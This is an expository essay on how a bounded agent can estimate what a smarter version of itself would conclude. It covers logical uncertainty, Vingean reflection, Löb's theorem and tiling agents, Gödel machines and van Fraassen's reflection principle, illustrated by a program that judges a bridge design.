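# How an agent can estimate what it would conclude if it were smarter

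## What it means to ask what a smarter version of yourself would conclude

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions based on them, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computing power. Bounded agents often have to act before they have finished thinking, and it would help them to know what they would have concluded if they had finished. Logicians, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on how an agent might estimate this without doing the rest of the thinking. They have partial answers to different parts of the problem, but no agreed theory.

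Suppose a computer program has one hour to judge the design of a road bridge. It has the complete design, a survey of the soil, and the traffic and wind loads the bridge must carry. It also has the code for a full structural analysis that would return either pass or fail, but running it would take a thousand hours on the same machine. The program therefore has to estimate how likely the analysis would be to return a pass.

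The version of the program that has finished the thousand hours is an example of a smarter self, meaning a version of the agent with more resources, more knowledge or a better design, whether or not it will ever exist. The program is forecasting what that version would conclude, which is slightly different from forecasting whether the bridge will stand. If the soil survey is wrong, the smarter version will reach the wrong conclusion even after a thousand hours of faultless calculation.

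### Thinking longer without learning anything new

The program is uncertain even though it has all the data it needs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an observer who knows exactly which algorithm a computer runs but can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer did not see, or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has never calculated. The observer can't learn how the coin fell without looking, but could work out the digit by thinking alone. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows, but that one has not computed, is called logical uncertainty. The program's uncertainty about the bridge is of this kind, because the design file and the code together already determine the verdict.

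Logical uncertainty comes in degrees, like uncertainty about a coin toss. If nobody has a quick way of guessing late digits of pi, a sensible reasoner gives about a 10 percent probability to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) considers a person who knows only that the digit in position 10^100 is odd. The digit must then be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, which seem equally likely, so the probability of a 7 rises to 20 percent. Completing the calculation would move it to 0 or 100 percent. The digit itself never changes, so these probabilities reflect how much the reasoner has worked out, not any randomness in mathematics. After its hour, the bridge program might similarly have found that the main girders carry their loads comfortably but not yet have reached the joints.

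Classical probability theory has no room for the 10 percent or the 20 percent. Write φ for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B.

Suppose the digit is a 7. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the law, Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation of φ gives Pr(φ) = 0. Either way, the reasoner can't be uncertain about φ. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

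The result assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of everything it believes. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a closed box containing a contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory works well when a person doesn't know which contraption is inside, but it assumes that anyone who knows exactly how the contraption is built also knows which chute the ball will drop into, however complex the contraption is.

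The theory assumes that thinking takes no time, so it cannot describe the bridge example. The program's probability of a pass would have to be 0 or 1 from the first second. Worse, the one-hour program and the thousand-hour program would hold identical beliefs, since the theory treats both as having finished. Because the theory does not distinguish an agent from the same agent with more time, we cannot use it to ask what the agent would conclude if it had more time.

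If a program starts from rough guesses and corrects them by the usual rules of probability whenever it proves something, its beliefs swing about instead of settling. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so none of the program's starting hypotheses is correct. The standard defence of probability theory, the Dutch book argument, also fails here. According to this argument, a reasoner with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bookmaker can construct such bets by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Complete immunity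 would require omniscience, so it is a poor standard for a reasoner with limited time.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) specifies the kind of algorithm a bounded agent needs. The algorithm M takes the number N of a logical sentence and returns a probability M(N) that the sentence is true, and its running time must stay below some fixed function of N. The time limit is part of the definition, much as the hour is part of the program's task.

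Some philosophers doubt that probabilities are the right description at all. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, considers a weak chess player whose move allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mate afterwards (the bishop goes there, you must reply in one of two ways, each reply loses), and none of the steps would be news to the player. If the player gave some probability to being safe, Schwarz asks what situation that was a probability of, since the player already knew the bishop could make that move. He concludes that the trouble is "one of access, not ignorance". Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, offer a model closer to this picture, in which a single state of mind consists of several sets of probabilities, each tied to a different kind of choice, and new batches of obvious logical information become available as the agent's attention shifts.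 Schwarz finds models of this type more promising but still too crude, because people can typically combine two or three known facts but fail at seven or eight.

The agent can forecast the verdict on the bridge without settling this dispute, because a forecast of "pass" is right or wrong whatever the 90 percent attached to it measures. But Schwarz's point matters in practice, because if the obstacle is access, how far an agent is from a conclusion depends on how it stores and retrieves what it knows. One program may then be much further from the verdict than another with the same file and the same hour to work.

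### Ways of being smarter

A smarter self could also have more memory, which is a separate advantage from more time. If a fine-grained model of the bridge does not fit in the machine's memory, extra hours with the coarse model will not make up for it. *Embedded Agency* treats this limit as normal for any agent that lives inside the world it reasons about, because the agent is smaller than that world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. If the smarter self has more time or memory but the same procedure and data, the agent's uncertainty about what the smarter self would conclude is purely logical.

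The problem changes if the smarter self will also have more knowledge, such as new soil borings from under the piers. The program must then guess both what the borings will show, which is ordinary uncertainty about the world, and what the analysis would make of each possible result. Classical probability theory handles the first guess well but doesn't help with the second.

"A better algorithm" could mean one that reaches the same verdict faster, in one hour instead of a thousand. The program is then still forecasting the same conclusion as before. But it could also mean an algorithm that considers something the old one ignored, such as metal fatigue, and then the verdict can change even with the same data and running time. To forecast that verdict, the program needs information about what the improvement consists of, which it may not have. People who say "if I were smarter" usually don't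 specify what the improvement would be, and much of the difficulty comes from this.

An agent might acquire a better algorithm through self-modification, a change that it makes to its own program, hardware or goals. Changes to goals matter because a bridge program could redesign itself into a far more powerful reasoner that prioritizes cheap steel over safety, and its verdict would then not answer the council's question. Self-modification is only one route to a better algorithm. *Embedded Agency* also mentions agents that build tools, build successors, or just keep learning.

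An agent can also gain power by working alongside copies of itself. A thousand copies running for one hour use as much computing time as one copy running for a thousand hours, but they will match its result only if the analysis divides into pieces that can be done in parallel. *Embedded Agency* describes a 2018 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues that arranges many simulated copies of a small agent in a large tree, with each copy working on part of a problem. The small agent still has to know how to divide the problem. For the bridge, that may be easy in some places, where each girder can be analysed separately, and hard in others, because the load on one joint depends on how its neighbours deform.

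### Selves that will run and selves that will not

Suppose the council has reserved the machine for the next six weeks, or about a thousand hours. The thousand-hour version of the program is then an actual future self, a later version of the agent that will run. If the program forecasts this afternoon that the verdict has a 90 percent chance of being "pass", anyone can compare the forecast with the verdict in six weeks. Over many bridges, one can check whether about nine in ten of the designs given 90 percent pass. If the council has no money for the run, the thousand-hour version is a hypothetical self, which the program reasons about but which may never run, and nobody will check the forecast.

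A hypothetical version of yourself has a definite conclusion if its code, data and running time are specified, just as a digit of pi has a definite value even if nobody ever calculates it. But a loose description, such as "what I would think if I were much wiser", fits many possible reasoners. They could reach different conclusions, and no fact would determine which of those conclusions is the right one.

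Work on logical uncertainty deals with both actual future selves and hypothetical ones, sometimes within one list of requirements. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues require a good reasoner working on a hard problem to expect her future self to have more accurate beliefs about it than she has now. They also require that the beliefs she gradually approaches be logically consistent. *Logical Induction* describes these as the beliefs a reasoner would have with infinite time to think, so they belong to a self that will never exist.

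A forecast can affect whether the smarter self it describes ever exists. If the program reports 99 percent, the council may well cancel the six-week run and start building. Only the doubtful designs then go through the full analysis, so the checked forecasts come mostly from hard cases, and it is hard to judge from them how accurate the confident forecasts were.

### An apparent paradox

Trying to estimate what a smarter version of yourself would conclude can look incoherent. If the program could work out within its hour what it would conclude after a thousand hours, it would already have the conclusion, and the longer run would add nothing. So either the program cannot work it out, or the thousand-hour version is not really smarter. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to an agent that builds a successor. If the parent could check what its successor would do in every scenario,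 it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter than the parent.

This is a good argument against exact prediction on every question, but an estimate doesn't have to reproduce the reasoning behind the conclusion. The program can give a late digit of pi a 10 percent chance of being 7 without calculating the digit, and over many such digits that estimate should be about right. If nine in ten earlier designs of the same type passed the full analysis, the program can give this one a 90 percent chance of passing without knowing anything about its stresses. *Embedded Agency* compares the situation to a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a later self who can see the streets.

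Sometimes a bounded agent can even be sure of what its smarter self would conclude. If one beam in a design is far too thin for its load, the agent can work out with five minutes of arithmetic that the design will fail the full analysis. An agent with a shortcut like that for every possible design would already be as good as its smarter self at judging designs, but an agent can have shortcuts for some designs without being that good. It remains unclear how much an agent can learn this way about a smarter self whose methods it does not fully understand.

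The reasons for estimating instead of improving are mostly practical. If analyzing one bridge design takes a thousand hours, a shortlist of fifty takes more than five and a half years on a single machine. The other reason is danger, which applies less to a fixed structural analysis than to an agent whose abilities could grow without a set limit. Soares and Fallenstein argue that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. They add that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, the outcome depends entirely on whether the original, less capable agent reasoned correctly about the modification. An agent that could get a usable estimate of the improved version's conclusions might not need to make that modification, provided that the estimation process did not itself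 become dangerous.

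## What an agent can and cannot know about a smarter version of itself

How well an agent can estimate what it would conclude if it were smarter depends on what it can know in advance about a smarter reasoner. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares studied this question for a self-improving agent that has to reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. According to *New report*, published by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they started from the premise that such an agent has to think about its successors abstractly because it can't predict in detail what a smarter agent will do. They call this the Vingean principle, and they call reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection.

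Soares and Fallenstein credit the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who took it from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account is reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

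The usual argument for the principle is that anyone who can predict an agent's moves can imitate them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't know all its moves in advance.

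A reader of that entry objected that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program on paper. That is true, but it would take far longer than any chess game, so the principle has to include a time limit. The bridge program could likewise "predict" the thousand-hour verdict by running the thousand-hour analysis. The principle also fails in very simple games. An adult who knows perfect play at noughts and crosses cannot lose to a superintelligent opponent. Even in chess, a weak player can often predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen.

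### Why no shortcut works for every question

Another argument, known as a diagonal argument, shows that every forecaster with a time limit gets some program wrong. Suppose a forecaster F can read any program's code and predict within an hour whether the program will return pass or fail. A program D can then run F on D's own code and return the opposite of what F predicts. F is therefore wrong about D, even though D needs only slightly more than an hour to run.

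Letting F give probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose D returns whichever verdict F rates less likely, and returns "fail" if F gives both 50 percent. F then always gives at least half of its probability to the wrong verdict. The best F can do is give each verdict 50 percent, which is uninformative.

D needs only a little more time than F to defeat it, so any smarter self with more time could defeat its earlier self's forecast in the same way, though most would have no reason to. A structural analysis won't behave like D because it doesn't use the forecast, but an opponent in a game might behave like D because it gains by being unpredictable.

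The same idea lies behind the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science whose first version Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n. Write DTIME(f(n)) for the set of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in at most a constant multiple of f(n) steps. For all ordinary choices of f and g, the theorem states:

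DTIME(f(n)) is strictly smaller than DTIME(g(n)) whenever f(n) log f(n) / g(n) tends to 0.

For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². When n is 1,000, n³ is a thousand times n², the same ratio as between the bridge program's thousand hours and its one hour. The theorem is about how running time grows with n, so it doesn't settle what happens at any single value of n. But it rules out a general method for compressing long computations into short ones.

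The theorem still leaves a lot of room for estimates. Any fast algorithm must go wrong on infinitely many inputs, since a programmer could correct a finite list of errors with a table. But the errors might be very rare, and a fast method that is right on 99 percent of bridges would be valuable. The theorem also doesn't show that structural analysis has no shortcut. Proving that about a problem people care about is usually very hard. As Schmidhuber (2003) remarks in *Gödel Machines*, running a program is sometimes, but not always, the fastest way to find out its output.

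### Foreseeing the outcome without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would play or how Kasparov would reply. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains why this was reasonable. They knew how the program searched through possible continuations of the game, so they could conclude that it would try to win and would be good at it. As a chess program gets stronger, we become more confident that it will win, even though we are less able to predict its next move.

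*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precise with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. You can always do this without bias. For example, if there are 20 legal moves and you know nothing else, you give each 5 percent. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, you expect each move with the same probability from RandomBlue as from Deep Blue, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

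The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is clearest when one of them makes a move you thought unlikely. If Deep Blue made it, the move is probably better than you realized, and you should now expect to do worse than you thought. If RandomBlue made it, the move is probably a bad one picked by chance, and you should expect to win sooner. A list of move probabilities therefore omits the fact that Deep Blue chose its move because the move was good. An unlimited reasoner could work out the whole game from the probabilities for each position, but a bounded agent can't, so it needs a separate belief about the outcome.

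Similarly, the bridge program may not know which joint is weakest but still be confident that the full analysis will find it, because it knows how the analysis works through the joints. This helps less than it does in chess. You can predict the result of a chess game from Deep Blue's skill because Deep Blue is built to win. From the quality of the full analysis, the program can infer only that the verdict will probably be correct, and it still needs evidence about the bridge to estimate whether that verdict will be pass or fail.

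Vingean reflection applies to everyday thinking as well as to successors. Arbital's example is a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know what the extra thoughts will be, or there would be no need to have them. Knowing that they will be attempts to win is enough to make the minute worth considering.

### Why the usual calculation fails

Decision theory normally tells an agent to work out the expected utility of each action, which is the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show what this involves when the action is to install a successor. Leaving aside the chance that something breaks the machine, the value of installing the successor is

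Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

Here o′ is something the successor might observe, P′(o′) is the probability of that observation, π′(o′) is what the successor would then do, and EU′ is the expected utility of doing it. The sum runs over every possible observation, so to calculate it directly, the parent has to know everything the successor would do. MIRI's announcement therefore lists expected utility maximization as a framework that violates the Vingean principle.

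A parent agent can't predict exactly what a smarter successor will choose, and the obvious ways around this don't work well. Backward induction, the standard method for planning several steps ahead, finds the best choice at each point by starting from the last decision and going back, which requires the parent to predict the successor's choices. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, assumes that its future versions will maximize expected utility, so it doesn't address whether a particular successor will. If the parent instead assigns probabilities to the successor's possible actions and treats each choice as a separate draw, it is modelling Deep Blue as RandomBlue, a player that picks each move at random according to those probabilities.

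One way to learn something about the sum without calculating each term is to prove a general statement that covers every term. Fallenstein and Soares study agents built this way. Each agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, may propose another action, but it must supply a formal proof that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default. A simple checker examines the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent follows the proposal. Otherwise, it takes the default.

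Nobody expects real agents to run entirely on formal proofs. Soares and Fallenstein defend the model by arguing that people already use formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that a machine about to redesign itself might need the same reliability.

We can give the bridge program a rule of this kind. It may return a pass only if it has a formal proof that the design meets the safety code, and otherwise it refers the design to an engineer. Now suppose it could hand over to a successor that runs a thousand times faster and follows the same rule. It doesn't know which designs the successor will pass, but it would like to argue as follows:

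1. The successor passes a design only if it has proved that the design meets the code.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So every design the successor passes meets the code.

The program can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The conclusion covers everything the successor does, even though the program hasn't predicted any of its actions. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) uses "tiling" to describe agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve building further similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In this theory, an agent may mention its successor's actions only inside general phrases such as "for every action it takes".

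### The Löbian obstacle

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that the program can't prove the second step in any useful way inside its own proof system, even though it already relies on that system for its own work.

Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves that □φ implies φ, then T proves φ.

The proof is short given Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves that □φ implies φ. Add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom, and call the result T*. Because T* proves that φ is false, it also proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so T* is consistent. This reasoning can be formalized in T*, so T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's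 theorem, T* must be inconsistent. That means "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

Now let φ be "this design meets the safety code". To trust its successor, the program needs to prove that □φ implies φ for every design. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every design meets the code, even a cardboard bridge. If the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), the program can prove that implication only for designs it can already prove meet the code. So the program gets nothing from the successor's proofs that it could not, in principle, have proved itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

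The obstacle is that the program can't endorse all of the successor's proofs before seeing them, which it needs to do to approve the successor in advance. It can still check each proof line by line once the successor has produced it, and accept the result. The obstacle doesn't imply that the successor is unsafe or that its proofs are wrong.

One way to get past the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves about whole numbers is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on up to T₇. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because the second step of the argument is now an axiom of T₇. The T₆ agent can approve a T₅ agent, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, which has no axiom of this kind, so the argument can't justify an eighth.

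Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only delay this. Each successor may be faster than its parent but can prove less, which is also an odd kind of improvement. For example, T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ can't. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider the chain a satisfactory solution.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent built simply to trust its successors could put off its goal forever, so formal logic may not be the only problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or leave it and face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that if it leaves the button, then at the next step it will either press it or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it is fine to leave it now. The same reasoning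 works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

This procrastination paradox requires only enough trust in one's later self, with no detailed assumptions about proofs. An agent based on ZFC escapes it because it can't prove that its successor is trustworthy, so it presses the button itself. The Löbian obstacle is therefore useful here, and any method of removing it must also avoid the paradox. Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough on its own. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and colleagues to avoid the obstacle has almost the same paradox.

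A more promising repair is for the agent to trust its successor only about certain claims. Fallenstein proved in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of sound proof systems in which each can prove that the next is right about claims of a certain form. The claim must be that some condition holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check the condition for any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form. An agent can use the sequence to justify any number of rewrites. But "someone will press the button eventually" does not have the right form, because no check up to a fixed time can refute it.

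Agents that care about the total of future rewards can sometimes use this result too, but only if they discount, giving later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite. Whatever happens after a late enough date then makes almost no difference, so the agent can restate a comparison between two plans as a claim of the permitted form. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata thought discounting would probably also deal with the paradox, which she described as infinite buck-passing. But she was not certain that we would want to discount, because discounting implies that a wonderful civilization that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends.

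Demski's *Understanding Trust* returns to expected utility. It sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance how to respond to everything it might observe. Demski wants to know which properties of an agent, such as avoiding catastrophic harm to people, would survive if the agent could modify itself.

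### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that improves itself by proof. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, the cost of each operation, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and the utility it is supposed to maximize. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than carrying on as before. If the searcher finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which can replace any of the old software, including the searcher.

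"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. So if the machine can prove that switching now is better, it has also proved that waiting is not worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal if its axioms are consistent. This does not guarantee that the machine will make any rewrites.

The proof only has to establish that the new program is more useful than the old one, not how useful it is. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It can't plan the best route in time, but it may easily be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. Similarly, a machine may be able to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the tiny effort of making the change. In such cases, an agent learns something reliable about an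 improved version of itself without working out what that version would do.

Such cases are probably uncommon. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some real improvements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and a machine with limited time may not have time to find proofs of others. The search he proposes divides its time among possible proof-generating programs according to their length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take around 3,000 years to give that program even one step. Schmidhuber allows for better starting points, and the machine could improve its own searcher, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

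Fallenstein and Soares add that the Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that it is consistent, or that a new version using the same proof system is. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so it might by luck "prove" that the best possible action is best and then take it. The Gödel machine can't rule out that it is inconsistent and would get this lucky if left unchanged, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

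Engineers often adopt new methods without proof because they did well in tests, and current self-improving programs do the same. This counts against Schmidhuber's answer to worries about unprovable improvements, which is that humans can't do much without a proof either. Testing is much easier than proof, but testing the current version may reveal little about the versions built from it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, discusses agents that edit their own code and keep building on the versions with the best scores on programming tests. It reports that a version's score doesn't reliably indicate how much further improvement it will lead to.

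Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that researchers should try again to use proofs with reflective programs, which can inspect and change themselves as they run. Researchers built many such systems, then largely moved on to safer techniques because the systems were so hard to reason about. Amin thinks software for checking formal proofs has since become practical at scale, and large language models can now propose changes together with the proofs. The proposer needn't be trustworthy, because a small, independent checker, which she calls the gate, rejects any change whose proof fails.

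Her main example is a programming language that can alter its own rule for applying functions. The expression (2 3 4) normally makes no sense, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change would make it multiply the three numbers, giving 24. The gate accepts this change because a proof in the Lean proof checker confirms that every program that worked before still gives the same result. For example, (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. That would change what existing programs do, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it.

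This avoids the step that caused trouble for the tiling agents, because the gate checks each change as it arrives and doesn't have to guarantee in advance everything a successor might prove. But the guarantee in her example is that old results are preserved. A new version of the bridge program would pass such a test if it just handled designs the old one couldn't, but would fail if it took metal fatigue into account and reversed some of the old verdicts, even if the new verdicts were right. Amin's general scheme allows other tests, though someone would have to define a better verdict precisely enough to prove that a new one qualifies. Her scheme also allows a program to change the gate's rules, subject to another gate one level up. She lists the theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

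### Does a finite universe remove the problem?

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Bill Hibbard argues that the logical obstacles come from an unnecessary assumption of infinity. Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to systems that include arithmetic with infinitely many numbers, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Hibbard points out that, according to current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so it can contain only finitely many possible environments, histories and agent programs. An agent can therefore replace "for every x" with a list that covers each x in turn, which reduces its reasoning to combinations of "and", "or" and "not". Such a theory is consistent and complete, and a mechanical procedure can decide every question in it. The agent could determine whether its successor is safe by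 checking every case.

This seems right as a point about logic. The Löbian obstacle doesn't show that facts about a finite successor are unknowable in principle. But the lists are far too long to write out. If the soil survey for the bridge has 400 yes-or-no entries, it has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible results, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Writing out the claim that the successor gives the right verdict for every possible survey would take more clauses than the universe has bits. The program would also have to work out what the successor would do in each case, which the Vingean principle rules out for a less powerful parent. The diagonal argument still applies too, because D needs only slightly more time than F.

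People usually prove things about very large finite sets with a general argument that covers all the cases. An agent that reasons this way can keep its proofs short, but it will likely want the kind of general principles that Hibbard hoped to do without. Limits on computing power don't automatically remove the self-reference problem either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed that write proofs about themselves and each other. This suggests that an agent with a more practical proof system than Hibbard's could meet the obstacle again, though it doesn't refute Hibbard, whose finite theory may be too simple to describe its own proofs.

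Hibbard considers inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed more serious than the logical problems. He notes that an agent can't use its limited resources to compute what it would compute with greater resources, at least not before it has to act. His agent instead tries to learn from its past how much better it does when its resources increase.

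## When the conclusions of a smarter self deserve to be adopted

Suppose the bridge program has a good estimate of what its thousand-hour version would conclude, perhaps from its records of earlier designs. It still has to decide whether to believe that conclusion. Deferring to another reasoner means adopting its opinion as your own once you learn it. *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents, objective chances and our own future opinions among the experts to which we might defer. Philosophers who write about deferring to oneself mostly mean an actual future self, but much of what they have found also applies to a hypothetical one.

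### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known rule in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Write P(A) for your present credence in a claim A, meaning how confident you are of it on a scale from 0 to 1, and P₊(A) for your credence at some later time. His reflection principle states:

P(A | P₊(A) = r) = r.

According to the Reflection principle, on the supposition that you will later give A a credence of r, you should give A a credence of r now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) explains that people who satisfy the principle treat their future selves as experts about everything.

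Usually you don't know what you will think later. The ordinary rules of probability then make your present credence an average over the possibilities:

P(A) = Σ P(A | P₊(A) = r) · P(P₊(A) = r) = Σ r · P(P₊(A) = r).

The last expression is your expected later credence, so the principle implies that your present credence should equal it. If the bridge program is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.3, its present credence should be 0.6. If it is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.7, its expected later credence is 0.8, so a program still at 0.6 should move to 0.8 now.

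You can sometimes reasonably predict which way your mind will change, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99 percent sure of becoming more confident. That likely rise is only one percentage point, and it is balanced by a 1 percent chance that their confidence will fall to zero.

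The principle limits how likely you can think a large rise is. Suppose your credence is p, and you think there is a probability q that it will later be at least x times as high. Those cases contribute at least q · x · p to your expected later credence, which has to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone who gives a claim 1 percent should think there is at most a 10 percent chance of later giving it 10 percent or more.

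Carlsmith found that one of his estimates failed a test of this kind. In a report on the risks of AI, he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5 percent, and the probability that AI systems advanced enough to pose the danger would exist by then at 65 percent. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8 percent, so he was predicting that if he saw such systems, he would be, on average, about 92 percent sure that there would be no such catastrophe. He realized he expected to be much more frightened than that, and decided 5 percent was too low.

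An agent should adopt the conclusions it expects to reach later only if its later self would be a good judge. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a flying phobia, who know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise it beforehand, because their later self will be judging out of fear. He says that deciding when to trust a later self is a judgement call, and that he tends to trust his own later self on questions about the future because it will have much more data.

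Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument against anyone who violates it. Suppose you think there is an even chance that your credence in A will be 0.9 tomorrow, but even on the supposition that it will be, you give A only 0.5. A bookmaker can then make you three offers:

1. Today he pays you $50 for a ticket that obliges you to pay him $100 if A is true. He cancels the deal unless your credence tomorrow is 0.9.
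2. Today he also offers you a side bet. You win $20 if your credence tomorrow is 0.9, and you lose $20 if it isn't.
3. If your credence tomorrow is 0.9, he offers to sell the ticket back to you for $90.

Each offer looks fair to you when he makes it. If your credence ends up at 0.9, you lose $40 on the ticket and win $20 on the side bet. If it doesn't, you lose $20 on the side bet, so you are $20 worse off either way.

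### Later selves that should not be believed

The argument has to be wrong somewhere, because it would also require you to believe a later self whose mind you know will be damaged. Briggs collects examples from several philosophers. In one by David Christensen, you are certain that you will soon take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the principle, you should already be 99 percent confident that you can fly this way.

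Forgetting causes the same trouble even when the agent is rational. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti at about one dinner in ten, so your later credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. That credence would be sensible for someone who has forgotten, but it gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating spaghetti. Similarly, a bridge program that has to delete half of its soil survey to make room for a longer calculation will reach its conclusion with less evidence than it has now.

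In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of mountains. You are now on the mountain path, so they will not alter your memories. But when you arrive, you will realize that you would remember mountains either way, and your credence that you came through them will drop to one half. The possibility of tampering is enough to make the later self's opinion worse, even though no tampering takes place.

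A machine could also give a person false beliefs while leaving their reasoning intact. Briggs considers a version of the flying example in which LSQ plants false evidence that, if true, would justify the conclusion. If someone wrote false soil measurements into the bridge program's memory, the program could reason without error for a thousand hours and still reach a worthless conclusion.

Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a reply to Briggs, argues that many of the examples she lists need adjusting before they count as counterexamples to the principle, but agrees that people can violate it without being incoherent.

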